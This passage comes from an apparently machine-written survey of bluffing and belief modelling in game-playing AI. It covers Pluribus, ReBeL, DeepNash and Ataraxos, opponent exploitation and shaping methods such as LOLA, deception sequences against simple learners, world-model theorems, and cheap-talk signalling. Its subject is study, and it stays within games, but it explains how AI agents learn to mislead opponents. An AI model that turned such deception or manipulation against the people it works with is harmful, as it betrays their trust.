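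Pluribus's probabilities do not exactly match those of an ideal observer. It acts on the strategy from the last iteration of its search, which avoids some poor actions that remain in the average across iterations, but it uses that average to update the probabilities. If an opponent makes a bet of an unexpected size, Pluribus repeats the search from the start of the betting round and keeps its earlier choices fixed only for the hand it holds. Its strategy for the other hands can then change after the fact, which also changes what the observer should have concluded.

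More importantly, none of these numbers describe the actual opponents. Pluribus has no access to their strategies, so it updates their ranges as if they played its own strategy. If a cautious professional raises only with a pair of aces or kings, Pluribus will still include in her range every hand with which it would have raised. It will also compute her beliefs about its cards as if she knew its strategy, even if she has never seen it play. It does not adapt to its opponents' tendencies or receive their identities, so it lacks the fourth grade, a model of a particular opponent's beliefs.

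Brown and Sandholm call this method "unsafe" search because it has no guarantee against exploitation, even in two-player games, and in some cases does very badly. They used it because careful versions win more in practice than the provably safe methods then available. Starting each search from the beginning of the betting round reduces the danger, because the search then allows for the opponents having played any strategy during that round.

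### Results against professionals

In the main experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. It won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand (48 mbb/game), with a standard error of 25 mbb/game. The big blind was $100, so Pluribus won $4.80 a hand, about what professionals commonly hope to win from much weaker players.

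The estimate is a little less than two standard errors above zero, and Brown and Sandholm judged it significant with a one-tailed test (p = 0.028). They had already removed much of the luck from the results, partly by using the program's estimates of what it would have earned with each hand on the list of possible hands. In a second experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. The copies won 32 mbb/game on average, with a standard error of 15 (p = 0.014).

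The professionals in the main experiment could learn each player's habits, because every player kept the same alias throughout and nobody hid which one was Pluribus. Pluribus had no way to learn the professionals' habits. Its success therefore shows that, at least over 10,000 hands, a program can bluff experts profitably without any information about what they believe.

### Public belief states

Other poker programs include beliefs in their description of the position. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with a card game in which two players each get one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, only a referee can see the cards. On each turn, a player announces the probability of each action for every card they might have, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities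 for the card they actually have. Everyone then updates the probabilities of which card each player has.

The two versions are strategically identical if both players' strategies are common knowledge in the original game. But the modified version has no private information, so a program similar to a chess program can play it. A position, which researchers call a public belief state, consists of the public events plus 104 probabilities, 52 for each player's card. A move is a list of 156 probabilities, one for each combination of card and action. In two-player zero-sum games, every public belief state has a single value, unlike the positions in ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

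A public belief state contains both the second and third grades: what the program should believe about its opponent's card, and what the opponent should believe about the program's card. The calculation assumes that each side knows the other's strategy, so their actual beliefs may differ.

DeepStack, a two-player program from 2017, used a neural network to estimate the value of such states. Brown and colleagues report that its developers trained the network on randomly generated beliefs, and compare this to learning Go from boards with stones placed at random. DeepStack relied on expert knowledge of poker to make this training work. Libratus, which beat four top professionals at two-player no-limit poker in 2017, avoided valuing unfinished positions. It generally waited to search until the third betting round, when it could calculate to the end of the hand. It still needed probabilities for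 the cards at the start of that calculation.

Brown and colleagues' own program, ReBeL, learns the values by self-play. It solves a small part of the game with CFR, uses the result as a training example for its value network, moves to one of the belief states that could follow, and repeats. It therefore trains on beliefs that arise in play. When Brown and colleagues trained a network on random beliefs instead, in a shortened form of hold'em, it learned nothing useful. Against Dong Kim, one of the professionals who had played Libratus, ReBeL won 165 mbb/game over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69 for the estimate. Libratus had beaten the four professionals by 147, but Kim, the best of them, by only 29, with an uncertainty of 78.

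Like Pluribus, ReBeL is not given its opponent's strategy during a real match. Brown and colleagues use a version of rock-paper-scissors to show how an error of a hundredth of a percentage point in a program's belief about its opponent can produce a terrible strategy. In this version, any win or loss involving scissors counts double, and the equilibrium is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. Suppose the program moves second and calculates that the first player plays 40.01% rock and 39.99% paper. Rock and paper then both earn a tiny profit and scissors makes a tiny loss, so the program has no reason to keep mixing all three and may play paper every time. An opponent who anticipates this can choose scissors and win two points a round.

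Their remedy is to stop the calculation at a random iteration and use the beliefs that follow from the strategies at that iteration. The program may then play rock with certainty on one occasion and scissors on another, but over many occasions the frequencies are close to equilibrium. Brown and colleagues prove this for two-player zero-sum games, given an accurate value network, and the proof holds whatever strategy the opponent uses. ReBeL's beliefs therefore have to be consistent with the strategies in its own calculation, but they don't have to be correct about the person it is playing.

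### DeepNash: bluffing without search

This approach depends on listing every hand a player could hold. Hold'em has 1,326. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways.

Players in Stratego see where the opponent's pieces are but not what they are. When one piece attacks another, both are revealed and the lower-ranking one is removed. The strongest piece is the 10, which loses only to an attacking Spy, a Bomb, or another 10. The Scout, ranked 2, is one of the weakest. Bombs and the Flag cannot move, and the player who captures the enemy Flag wins.

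Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program called DeepNash for this game. It learned by reinforcement learning, in which actions that lead to wins become more probable, and it played only against itself. Ordinary self-play tends to go in circles when information is hidden, as each strategy gives way to one that beats it. DeepNash's training method adjusts the reward to prevent this. If π(a) is the probability of an action and π_ref(a) is its probability under a fixed reference strategy, a player who takes the action loses

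η × log(π(a) / π_ref(a))

from the reward, and the opponent gains the same amount. The constant η was 0.2. An action that has become much more common than in the reference strategy is penalised, so the strategies settle down. Their resting point becomes the new reference, and the process starts again.

Perolat and colleagues demonstrate the method on matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ. The reference strategy at first shows heads 99.9% of the time. After one round of training, the first player shows heads 89.6% of the time and the second 26.3%. Repeating the process brings both closer to the equilibrium of 50%. The method provably converges in simple games, but in Stratego a neural network could only approximate it, over about 5.5 billion games.

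The finished program bluffed in matches against people on Gravon, an online games site. In one, DeepNash used an unrevealed Scout to chase the opponent's 8, as a player might with the 10. The opponent lured the supposed 10 next to a Spy, attacked it with the Spy, and lost the Spy. In another match, DeepNash moved its 10 and the opponent attacked it with an 8, apparently taking it for a weaker piece. In a third, it moved a Scout towards the opponent's 10 as if the Scout were a Spy, which helped it to capture a 5 a few moves later. DeepNash also once gave zero probability to capturing a 6 with its 9, likely because the capture would have revealed the 9.

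Perolat and colleagues chose these examples and described them as a human observer would. The opponents reacted as if they had been fooled, but that doesn't show that DeepNash calculated what they would think.

Perolat and colleagues say that DeepNash has no explicit opponent model and does not track the likelihood of the opponent's hidden state. However, at every move, its network receives a table of the types each of the opponent's pieces could be, and another of what its own pieces could be from the opponent's point of view. Both give equal probability to every arrangement consistent with the rules. For example, before any piece is revealed, a piece that has moved has a 1 in 33 chance of being the 10, because 33 of the 40 pieces can move.

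This second table falls just short of the third grade because it gives what an observer who knew the rules but not the strategy would infer. The Scout bluff worked because the opponent saw the piece chasing an 8 and suspected it was the 10. The table misses that inference, since it would give the same probability to any unrevealed piece that had moved. The network also receives the last 40 moves, from which it could have learned that chasing makes a piece look strong. These matches cannot show whether it holds that connection as an internal estimate of the opponent's belief.

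For the matches against humans, the developers added a rule to make the tables more accurate. For instance, if a piece passes up a safe chance to capture a revealed 9 or 8, the rule removes the 10 from its possible types, on the assumption that a 10 would always make the capture. Perolat and colleagues observed that the rule had its effect mostly through the table for DeepNash's own pieces, where it prevented some inconsistent bluffs, such as pretending that a piece was the 10 after it had already behaved unlike one. The developers had therefore written a little explicit reasoning about what the human could infer into the program by hand. The rule seemed to help against people, but it did not significantly raise DeepNash's win rate against a copy of itself without the rule.

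DeepNash won 42 of its 50 ranked matches on Gravon and came third in both the 2022 and the all-time rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight earlier programs. The ranking was less impressive than it sounds. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) points out that most players had left Gravon by then and only 25 appear in its final 2022 ranking. The opponents also did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses in it. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, including to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

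### Ataraxos: Stratego with a belief network

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, was the first to beat the best human players at Stratego. It played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer had been told that the program would not adapt to him, so he could keep exploiting any weakness he found. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games. Its training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

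Ataraxos does use a belief model. After self-play training, the developers trained a separate network to predict the types of the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see. They could do this because self-play games record the true types. The belief network has 57 million adjustable parameters, almost four times as many as the network that chooses moves. During a game, the program selects each move as follows.

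1. The belief network generates possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces. If there are 20 legal moves, it generates about 50.
2. For each legal move and each arrangement, the program plays on for 40 moves, using the move network for both sides.
3. The move network estimates the chances of winning from the positions reached, and the program averages the estimates for each legal move.
4. The program raises the probability of moves with high averages, while a penalty keeps the result close to what the move network would have done. It then picks a move at random using the new probabilities.

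The belief network estimates hidden facts, so it belongs to the second grade. Because it learned from self-play, it gives the probabilities that would be right if the opponent played like Ataraxos. The same moves produce the same probabilities whether a champion or a beginner makes them.

Ataraxos always starts its search from its real pieces, unlike Pluribus, which also plans for hands it might have held. The search can still favor a bluff because the simulated opponent chooses moves using only what the real opponent could see. If an unrevealed Scout chases an 8, the simulated opponent sees an unknown piece chasing an 8 and reacts in a way shaped by self-play. The search therefore accounts for how the opponent's inference affects its moves, but no number in the search represents the inference itself. The inputs, like DeepNash's, do include a crude table of how the program's own pieces look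 to the opponent.

Human players found the program's pieces unusually hard to identify. They reported that it used some bluffs less often than people do and made others that people consider too risky.

Sokota and colleagues also measured how much the beliefs contributed. The table shows playing strength in Elo points, where a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 64%.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo | 95% interval |
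|---|---|---|
| Move network alone, no search | 2095 | 2091–2100 |
| Search with learned beliefs | 2218 | 2177–2266 |
| Search with beliefs that assume random play | 2148 | 2108–2188 |
| Search with learned beliefs but no penalty for leaving the move network's strategy | 1733 | 1701–1761 |

Search helped even when the beliefs didn't account for what an opponent's choices might reveal. Using learned beliefs added about 70 more points, although the two intervals overlap slightly. Removing the penalty hurt performance much more than removing the learned beliefs. Sokota and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the search exploits quirks of the move network that other opponents don't share.

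### Does search need beliefs?

These programs suggest that a program needs beliefs to search soundly during play, but can play without them if it trains a good enough strategy beforehand.

The evidence for the second half is strong. Cepheus is almost unbeatable using only a table. Ataraxos also has a version for Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces a side. Its belief network was not ready when testing began, so the move network played without search against three two-time world champions. It won all three 50-game series, by 29 games to 17, 36 to 12 and 26 to 21, with the rest drawn. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a network trained to play a real-time strategy game with hidden information and rewarded only for winning. The network beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

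However, how well a strategy does without search depends on the game. Niemeijer, who had lost the closest of the Barrage series, played another 50 games against the version with search and lost 31 to 14, even though he had already had 50 games to learn the program's style. According to Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, programs without search were still not competitive in chess, Go and poker. The Stratego networks, unlike Cepheus, had simple probability tables among their inputs.

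The first half of the rule holds only for some beliefs. In their 2023 paper, Sokota and colleagues note that earlier search methods with sound guarantees all relied on some form of public belief state, which includes an observer's beliefs about the searching player's own cards. They then present a method that doesn't need one, which Ataraxos later used. It treats each search as one more small step of training, applied only to the current decision. It requires a way to sample the hidden facts, given what the searching player has seen, and a trained strategy to simulate what happens next.

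For games in which all players share the same payoff, they prove that updating every decision point in this way never makes the strategy worse, provided the step is small enough. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, the method matched or beat searches based on public belief states while using about a hundredth of the search time. The guarantee is weaker for two-player zero-sum games because it depends on the underlying training method converging to an equilibrium. The training method has converged reliably in experiments, but they do not prove that it will. The search method also significantly improved play in two adversarial games with almost no public information: versions of Hex and tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's moves.

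A program can therefore keep its search balanced by using an explicit third-grade belief or by staying close to a strategy that is already balanced. Pluribus needs the list of its own possible hands because it computes a new strategy for the rest of the betting round, which could otherwise reveal its cards. Ataraxos changes its trained strategy only slightly at each move, so the bluffs and strong moves that were balanced through self-play stay roughly in balance.

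Programs can less easily do without second-grade beliefs, because the result of a move usually depends on the hidden cards or pieces. One of DeepNash's safeguards did work without them. Before each move, it looked two steps ahead and assumed that the opponent's hidden pieces were whatever would suit DeepNash best. If a move looked worse than the current position even then, the program discarded it. This caught some blunders and affected fewer than 1.5% of DeepNash's turns on Gravon. But Perolat and colleagues note that the resulting values can't be used to tell which of the remaining moves is better, and a program deciding whether to bluff has to choose between moves of that kind.

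## When does beating a particular opponent require a model of that opponent?

Pluribus and the Stratego programs play every opponent the same way. Exploiting a particular opponent's errors requires some information about that opponent, though a little can be enough.

### Two kinds of opponent

Suppose the pot is 2 chips, a bet is 1 chip, and the program has a hand that cannot win if the opponent calls. A bluff wins 2 chips if she folds and loses 1 if she calls. If she folds with probability *f*, the bluff earns on average

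2*f* − (1 − *f*) = 3*f* − 1

compared with giving up. It breaks even when *f* is 1/3, which is the equilibrium folding rate for this pot and bet.

Now suppose that half of all opponents are callers, who fold 20% of the time, and half are folders, who fold 60% of the time. A bluff loses 0.4 chips on average against a caller and wins 0.8 against a folder. If the program cannot tell them apart, it does best by bluffing every time, which earns 0.2 chips per hand on average. If it knew each opponent's type, it would bluff only against folders and earn 0.4.

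The program can learn the opponent's type from her responses. Callers call 80% of the time and folders call 40% of the time, so one call lowers the probability that she is a folder from 1/2 to 1/3. The next bluff then has an expected gain of zero. After two calls the probability is 1/5 and the expected gain is −0.16, so a program that considers only the next hand should stop bluffing.

A program could do the same without calculating any probabilities, using the rule "stop after two calls". The rule is only slightly more complicated if she sometimes folds. Each fold triples the odds that she is a folder, each call halves them, and bluffing is profitable as long as the odds are better than one to two. So the program should stop bluffing when the number of calls exceeds 1 + 1.58 times the number of folds. This rule makes the same decision as the Bayesian calculation after every sequence of calls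 and folds, and training by reward alone could find it.

Stopping after two called bluffs is a mistake in a long match. A folder calls the first two bluffs 16% of the time, and the program then stops bluffing permanently against an opponent who would yield an average of 0.8 chips per bluff, because without bluffing it gets no more evidence of how she responds. A third bluff loses 0.16 chips on average, but the opponent folds to it 28% of the time, and each later bluff is then worth about 0.11 chips. The third bluff is therefore worth making if more than five chances to bluff remain after it. To decide when to stop, the program still needs only the two counts and the number of chances left.

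The counts don't include the opponent's beliefs, but the program doesn't need them. One player might fold because she thinks the program never bluffs, and another because she hates losing chips. If they fold equally often, the program should treat them alike.

### When past conduct stops being a guide

Suppose an opponent has folded to six bluffs and called four. She then sees a log of the program's hands with every bluff marked, and calls every bet from then on. Under the counting rule, the program stops bluffing only after her eleventh call, including the first four, so it loses seven more chips before it stops. Giving recent hands more weight would shorten the delay but make the program's estimates noisier.

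If the program had no sign that the opponent had read the log, a model of her beliefs would not help, because the program would still have to wait for her calls before it could adjust. If the program could see her reading the log, a simple learned reaction might be enough. A network trained against many opponents, some of whom read logs, could learn to stop bluffing after that event. It would need one more input, but not a variable for what she thinks.

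A model of an opponent's beliefs becomes useful when the program faces an unfamiliar event. For example, the opponent might read another program's log, read a forged log that contains no bluffs, or take the program's real log but never open it. The best response in each case depends on how often the opponent now thinks the program bluffs. A program that estimates this belief can use the estimate in all three cases, whereas a program with separate learned reactions needs training examples that resemble each of them.

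*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) shows how a program can store an estimate of another agent's beliefs. Its agent has one variable for its own beliefs about the world and another for what it thinks the other agent believes. Because the two can differ, the agent can represent knowing something that the other does not.

### Inferring a strategy from play

*Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2005) extends the Bayesian calculation from two known types of opponent to the many complete strategies a real poker opponent might use. The program starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each strategy. After each hand, it multiplies each strategy's probability by how likely that strategy was to produce the observed actions. If a hand ends in a fold, the opponent's cards stay hidden, so the program adds up the likelihoods for all the cards the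 opponent could have held.

The program then needs to choose its own strategy, and Southey and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. The Bayesian best response earns the most on average over all the strategies the opponent might have. The second method plays the best response to the opponent's most probable strategy. The third, Thompson's response, picks one of the opponent's possible strategies at random, according to their current probabilities, and plays the best response to it. The randomness makes the program less likely to get stuck on an early mistake.

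Southey and colleagues tested the methods in matches of 200 hands, mostly using Leduc hold'em, a small game they had designed with six cards and two betting rounds. At the start of each match, the program drew 1,000 possible strategies from its prior. When the opponent's strategy came from the same prior, which they point out is the best possible case for a Bayesian program, the second and third methods reached a steady winning rate within the first ten hands. Against an equilibrium player, a single strategy dominated the 1,000 candidates in fewer than 20 hands, although none had to be close to the opponent's actual strategy. They suggest that a larger sample would reduce this effect.

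Vexbot, an older program that relied on observed frequencies without a prior, sometimes did worse. It could estimate that its opponent always had a winning hand and begin to fold, which kept it from seeing the cards that would have corrected the error. The counting rule that gives up on a folder after two calls has a similar problem.

For full Texas hold'em, an expert built a prior from ten numbers. Five describe the opponent's own habits, such as how often she bluffs compared with the equilibrium rate, and five describe her model of how the program plays. The prior therefore allows for opponents who expect different amounts of bluffing, which comes close to the fourth grade on the belief scale. However, Southey and colleagues used these numbers only to generate plausible strategies, and they assumed each opponent's strategy stays fixed throughout the match. They called this assumption unrealistic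 but put off the problem of opponents who learn, noting that deceiving such opponents is hard even in very small games.

A recurrent network, which carries information from one hand to the next, can do without a prior written by its developers. If they train it against a mixture of opponents who tend to call and opponents who tend to fold, and reward it only for winning chips, it can do best by remembering something equivalent to the counts of calls and folds. Its training opponents then serve as the prior, and it may play badly against an opponent unlike any of them.

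### The price of exploitation

To see what exploitation puts at risk, suppose half of the program's hands are certain winners and half are hopeless. It always bets its winners, and as before, the pot is 2 chips and the bet is 1 chip. At equilibrium, it bluffs with a third of its hopeless hands, so one bet in four is a bluff. The table shows how many chips the program takes per hand on average, including the pot.

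| Program's strategy with hopeless hands | Against a caller | Against a folder | Against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluff | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Bluff a third of the time | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Always bluff | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.00 |

Against an opponent who folds, always bluffing earns 0.27 chips per hand more than the equilibrium strategy. But if she starts to call every time, it earns 0.33 less. She might have folded early on to encourage the bluffs. Ge and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* that existing exploitation methods are often vulnerable to this kind of deception and to ordinary errors in the opponent model.

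A method called the restricted Nash response limits the danger. The designer assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability *p* and otherwise plays as damagingly as possible, then computes an equilibrium for this altered game. Suppose the opponent in the example is modeled as a folder. If *p* is less than 5/9, the unrestricted part of her play can bring her overall folding rate down to a third, so the program should bluff at the equilibrium rate. If *p* is greater than 5/9, she folds more than a third of the time even if the unrestricted part always calls, so the program should bluff with every hopeless hand. In full-scale poker, different decisions switch at different values of *p*, so the strategy becomes exploitative more gradually as *p* rises.

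Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, studied a stricter standard. A player exploits safely if it can still expect at least the value of the game over the whole match, whatever the opponent does. It can therefore risk only what it has already gained from the opponent's errors. In the table, equilibrium bluffing earns 1.33 against both callers and folders, so the program gains nothing to risk from either. A safe player would have to wait for a different mistake, such as an opponent in Kuhn poker calling a bet with the jack. The jack cannot win, so she loses one chip more than she would by folding. One chip would cover three hands of always bluffing in the table's game, because doing so can reduce the program's winnings by at most a third of a chip per hand.

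The standard is hard to apply to large games, where programs have only approximate equilibria. Jeary and Turrini (2023) require only that the program never do worse than its starting strategy would in the worst case. They tested their algorithms on simplified forms of poker. Ge and colleagues similarly propose that adapting to an opponent should not make a program more exploitable.

A program also needs many hands to learn how to exploit an opponent. To estimate one folding rate to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, it needs to see roughly 100 responses. Southey and colleagues note that a match against a person may last only two or three hundred hands, and that in Texas hold'em a program will almost never see exactly the same decision twice. The program therefore has to guess how an opponent's behaviour in one situation relates to her behaviour in others. In 2019, Brown and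 Sandholm judged that existing exploitation methods needed too much data to compete with human ability outside small games.

### Shaping an opponent who learns

The methods so far treat the opponent's strategy as something to discover. If she is learning too, the program's play also affects what she will do later. An algorithm called LOLA, short for learning with opponent-learning awareness, takes this effect into account. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, give its update for the first of two players as

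Δθ₁ = ∇_θ₁ V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that define each player's strategy, V₁ is the first player's expected payoff, and Δθ₂ is the second player's next learning step. The symbol ∇ means that the first player changes θ₁ in the direction that raises the payoff fastest. An ordinary learner would leave out Δθ₂. Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, LOLA also takes into account how the first player's current strategy affects what the opponent learns.

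In the game from the table, let β be the probability that the program bluffs with a hopeless hand. If the opponent learns with step size α, she changes her folding rate by α(1 − 3β)/2, so she folds less when more than a third of hopeless hands are bluffs. An ordinary learner changes β in proportion to (3*f* − 1)/2. LOLA adds

(3α/2)(1 − 3β)

to this. Suppose the opponent folds 60% of the time, the program bluffs with two thirds of its hopeless hands, and α is 0.1. The ordinary term is 0.4 and LOLA's addition is −0.15. The program still increases its bluffing, but by less, because more bluffs would teach her to call.

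LOLA needs a model of how the opponent learns, including the opponent's strategy, payoffs and step size. It does not need to represent the opponent's beliefs, because it only has to predict how the opponent's behavior will change. A later method, M-FOS, does not need a specific model of how the opponent learns, because it treats shaping opponents as a learning problem in its own right. Sane and colleagues keep LOLA's structure but apply it to observers' beliefs about hidden roles.

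Ahmadi and colleagues studied opponents with a simpler way of learning: they count how often the player has chosen each action and ignore the order. The main example is an opponent who always picks the action that would have earned the most against the player's past choices. This rule is sensible if the player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. They define the deception bonus as how much more the player earns from the best sequence of actions than from the best fixed strategy the player could have announced in advance.

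In one of their games, the player and an opponent play matching pennies for one point a round. The opponent wins if the coins match, but can also sit out for a tiny gain. The player's best announcement is a 50–50 mix of heads and tails, but the opponent responds by sitting out, so the player earns nothing.

Suppose instead that the player alternates, starting with tails. After an odd number of rounds, tails is one ahead, so the opponent plays tails, and the player wins a point by showing heads. After an even number, the counts are equal and the opponent sits out. The player therefore wins about half a point per round for as long as the game lasts. The opponent is wrong every time it acts on its expectation, but the player only has to remember which side it showed last.

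Ahmadi and colleagues also prove results about how hard it is to find such sequences:

- If the player has few actions, an exact method fills in a table with the best payoff for every combination of counts. With two actions and 100 rounds, this takes about 10,000 entries.
- If the opponent remembers only the last *m* rounds, a faster method earns at least half of the best possible payoff, provided payoffs are never negative. Its running time grows only polynomially with *m* when the number of actions is fixed.
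- If the player knows only that the opponent uses one of several rules with limited memory, it can still earn about half of the best possible payoff in a long game. The proof assumes an action that gives both players zero and can be repeated to clear the opponent's memory.
- If the number of actions can grow, finding a sequence within any constant factor of the best payoff is NP-hard against an opponent who remembers every round, even in zero-sum games. No efficient method can do this for every game unless P equals NP.

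When the opponent is unknown, the designer prepares one good sequence for each rule the opponent might use. During the game, the player uses the sequences with higher payoffs more often while still trying the others. The designer needs models of the possible opponents to prepare the sequences, but the player can choose among the sequences by their payoffs alone, without working out which rule the opponent uses.

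In random zero-sum games, the average deception bonus rose with the number of actions and roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. It was consistently small in random games where the players' payoffs were independent, perhaps because those games have more outcomes that suit both players.

These opponents are unusually easy to fool. Anyone who paid attention to the order of the player's actions would soon notice that the player was alternating. In this model, the opponent's expectations depend only on the count of the player's past actions, so a player that keeps this count has, in practice, a model of the opponent's beliefs. This no longer holds when the opponent can learn from other sources, such as the log of past hands.

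### Proofs that capable agents contain models

So far, simple records have often worked in place of a model of the opponent. Some recent theorems seem to conflict with this, because they prove that sufficiently capable agents must contain a model of their environment, however they were trained.

The best-known result is in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). The agent in the paper receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. Its world model is the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. Richens and colleagues recover these probabilities by giving the agent choices between two incompatible goals.

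Suppose a bluff makes a certain opponent fold 60% of the time. One could ask the agent to commit to either at most *k* folds or more than *k* folds over the next 100 bluffs. A capable agent will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is small and "at most *k*" when *k* is large. It will switch at around *k* = 60, so its choices reveal the folding rate even if nobody can inspect its internals.

If *P* is the true probability, the error in the recovered value is at most

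√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where *n* is the largest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For a probability of 60%, goals of 101 steps and no failures, the bound is about seven percentage points. For an agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible one, it is about ten.

In an experiment with a random environment of 20 states, every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. Richens and colleagues still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

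The theorem does not apply to a program like Cepheus, whose only goal is to win chips and which cannot be given other goals, such as making an opponent fold at most 40 times. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent may need no world model if all its goals concern what happens immediately after its next action. Even where the main theorem applies, they stress that it shows only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses a model to plan.

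The proof also assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment and that the probabilities never change. An opponent with a fixed folding rate satisfies the second condition and is part of the environment. The agent must then encode her behaviour but not the reasons for it. If she learns, her folding rate depends on what she has learned, which the agent cannot see. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the same difficulty for agents that cooperate, since changes in a partner's behaviour appear as noise in a world model built for a single agent.

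### Do the proofs extend to an opponent's beliefs?

One way to extend the theorems is to treat the opponent's beliefs as a hidden part of the environment. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a result for hidden states that applies directly to the example of the log. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but the opponent folds 60% of the time after one and 20% after the other, because in the second case she has read the log. The agent must predict whether she will fold.

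If the agent's memory is the same after both histories, it has to make the same prediction after both, and its best choice is to predict a call. This is right 80% of the time after the second history, which is the best possible, but only 40% of the time after the first, where the best possible is 60%. The agent's success rate is therefore a third below the best possible after the first history and equal to it after the second. The average shortfall is a sixth, which is exactly the lower bound given by Nayebi's theorem. An agent with a smaller average shortfall must have a memory that differs between the two histories.

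So an agent that predicts well in both cases must register that something relevant has happened to the opponent. But the theorem does not determine what the memory represents. It could contain a detailed model of her beliefs, or a single switch that turns on when she opens the log. Nayebi also proves that if two nearly optimal agents store no more than they need for the same tasks, their memories differ only in how the contents are labelled. In this case, variables for "she expects bluffs" and "she opened the log" would count as the same memory.

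The tasks determine which distinctions the agent needs to make. If opponents in training only ever read genuine logs, the agent does not need to distinguish genuine logs from forgeries. Adding forged, irrelevant and unopened logs would force it to make more distinctions, and a compact estimate of the opponent's beliefs would become an increasingly efficient way to make them. This is a reason to expect such an estimate to emerge, but the theorem does not prove that it must.

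*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result of Richens and colleagues to agents that act at random and cannot see the full state. A sufficiently capable agent must encode the probabilities that govern hidden states if its goals refer to those states, even if it cannot tell when it has achieved a goal. But Cifuentes notes that even an optimal agent need not know the hidden world if its goals refer only to what it can observe.

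The goals in games are usually observable. A poker program gains when its opponent folds, whatever she believes, and it can observe the fold. The theorem would apply to beliefs only if the agent were rewarded for putting an opponent into a particular state of belief, such as certainty that the program has the king. Even then, the proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. This may not be true, because an opponent who has read the log may never return to her earlier ignorance.

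An earlier theorem bears more directly on the use of a belief model. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that is told how its environment has changed and must keep making good decisions without retraining. They prove that if the agent can cope with changes to every relevant variable, including ones it cannot observe, then a causal model of how those variables affect one another can be recovered from its decisions. This holds for almost all decision problems of the kind they study.

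In poker, such an agent would have to respond well when told that its opponent now thinks it never bluffs, or that she has stopped paying attention to bet sizes. To do this for every such change, it would have to encode how her beliefs affect whether she folds. But the proof covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as classifying an image or diagnosing a patient. A bluff works by changing what the opponent does, so the theorem does not cover it. Richens and Everitt say this restriction mainly simplifies the proofs, and they expect that they could remove it.

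Removing it would not make the theorem apply to the poker and Stratego programs. Pluribus has no input for statements about what an opponent believes, and it does not need to respond to such statements to win at poker.

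## When do learning agents begin to send misleading signals on their own?

A failed poker bluff loses chips, but a player can send many other signals without losing anything. Economists call such a message cheap talk if it also commits the sender to nothing. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) adds that the receiver cannot verify it. Lying then carries no direct penalty, but a learning program that gains from false messages may not send only those, because the receiver may also be learning and can start to ignore its messages.

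### How much cheap talk can convey

In a sender-receiver game, the sender knows something the receiver does not and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects both. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out what such messages can convey at equilibrium when the two players prefer different actions.

In the standard example, the sender sees a number *x*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the receiver chooses an action *y*. The receiver loses (*y* − *x*)² and so wants to match the number. The sender loses (*y* − *x* − *b*)² and so wants an action higher than the number by *b*, the sender's bias. Suppose *b* is 0.1. If the receiver takes reports at face value, a sender who sees 0.5 will report 0.6. A receiver who expects this will subtract 0.1, and the sender will then want to add more, so exact reports cannot be an equilibrium.

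Vague reports can be. Suppose the sender says only "low" or "high", depending on whether *x* is below a cut-off *c*. The receiver's best response is the middle of the range, which is *c*/2 for "low" and (1 + *c*)/2 for "high". A sender exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between the two messages, so the action this sender wants, *c* + *b*, has to lie halfway between the receiver's two responses:

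*c* + *b* = (1 + 2*c*)/4, which gives *c* = 1/2 − 2*b*

With a bias of 0.1, "low" means below 0.3, and the receiver's average squared error falls from 0.083 without any message to 0.031. A bias below 1/12 would allow three categories, and even smaller biases would allow more. If the bias is 1/4 or greater, there is no cut-off, so the sender can convey nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibrium messages always divide the possibilities into ranges. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two players' preferences become more similar, provided they use the equilibrium with the most categories.

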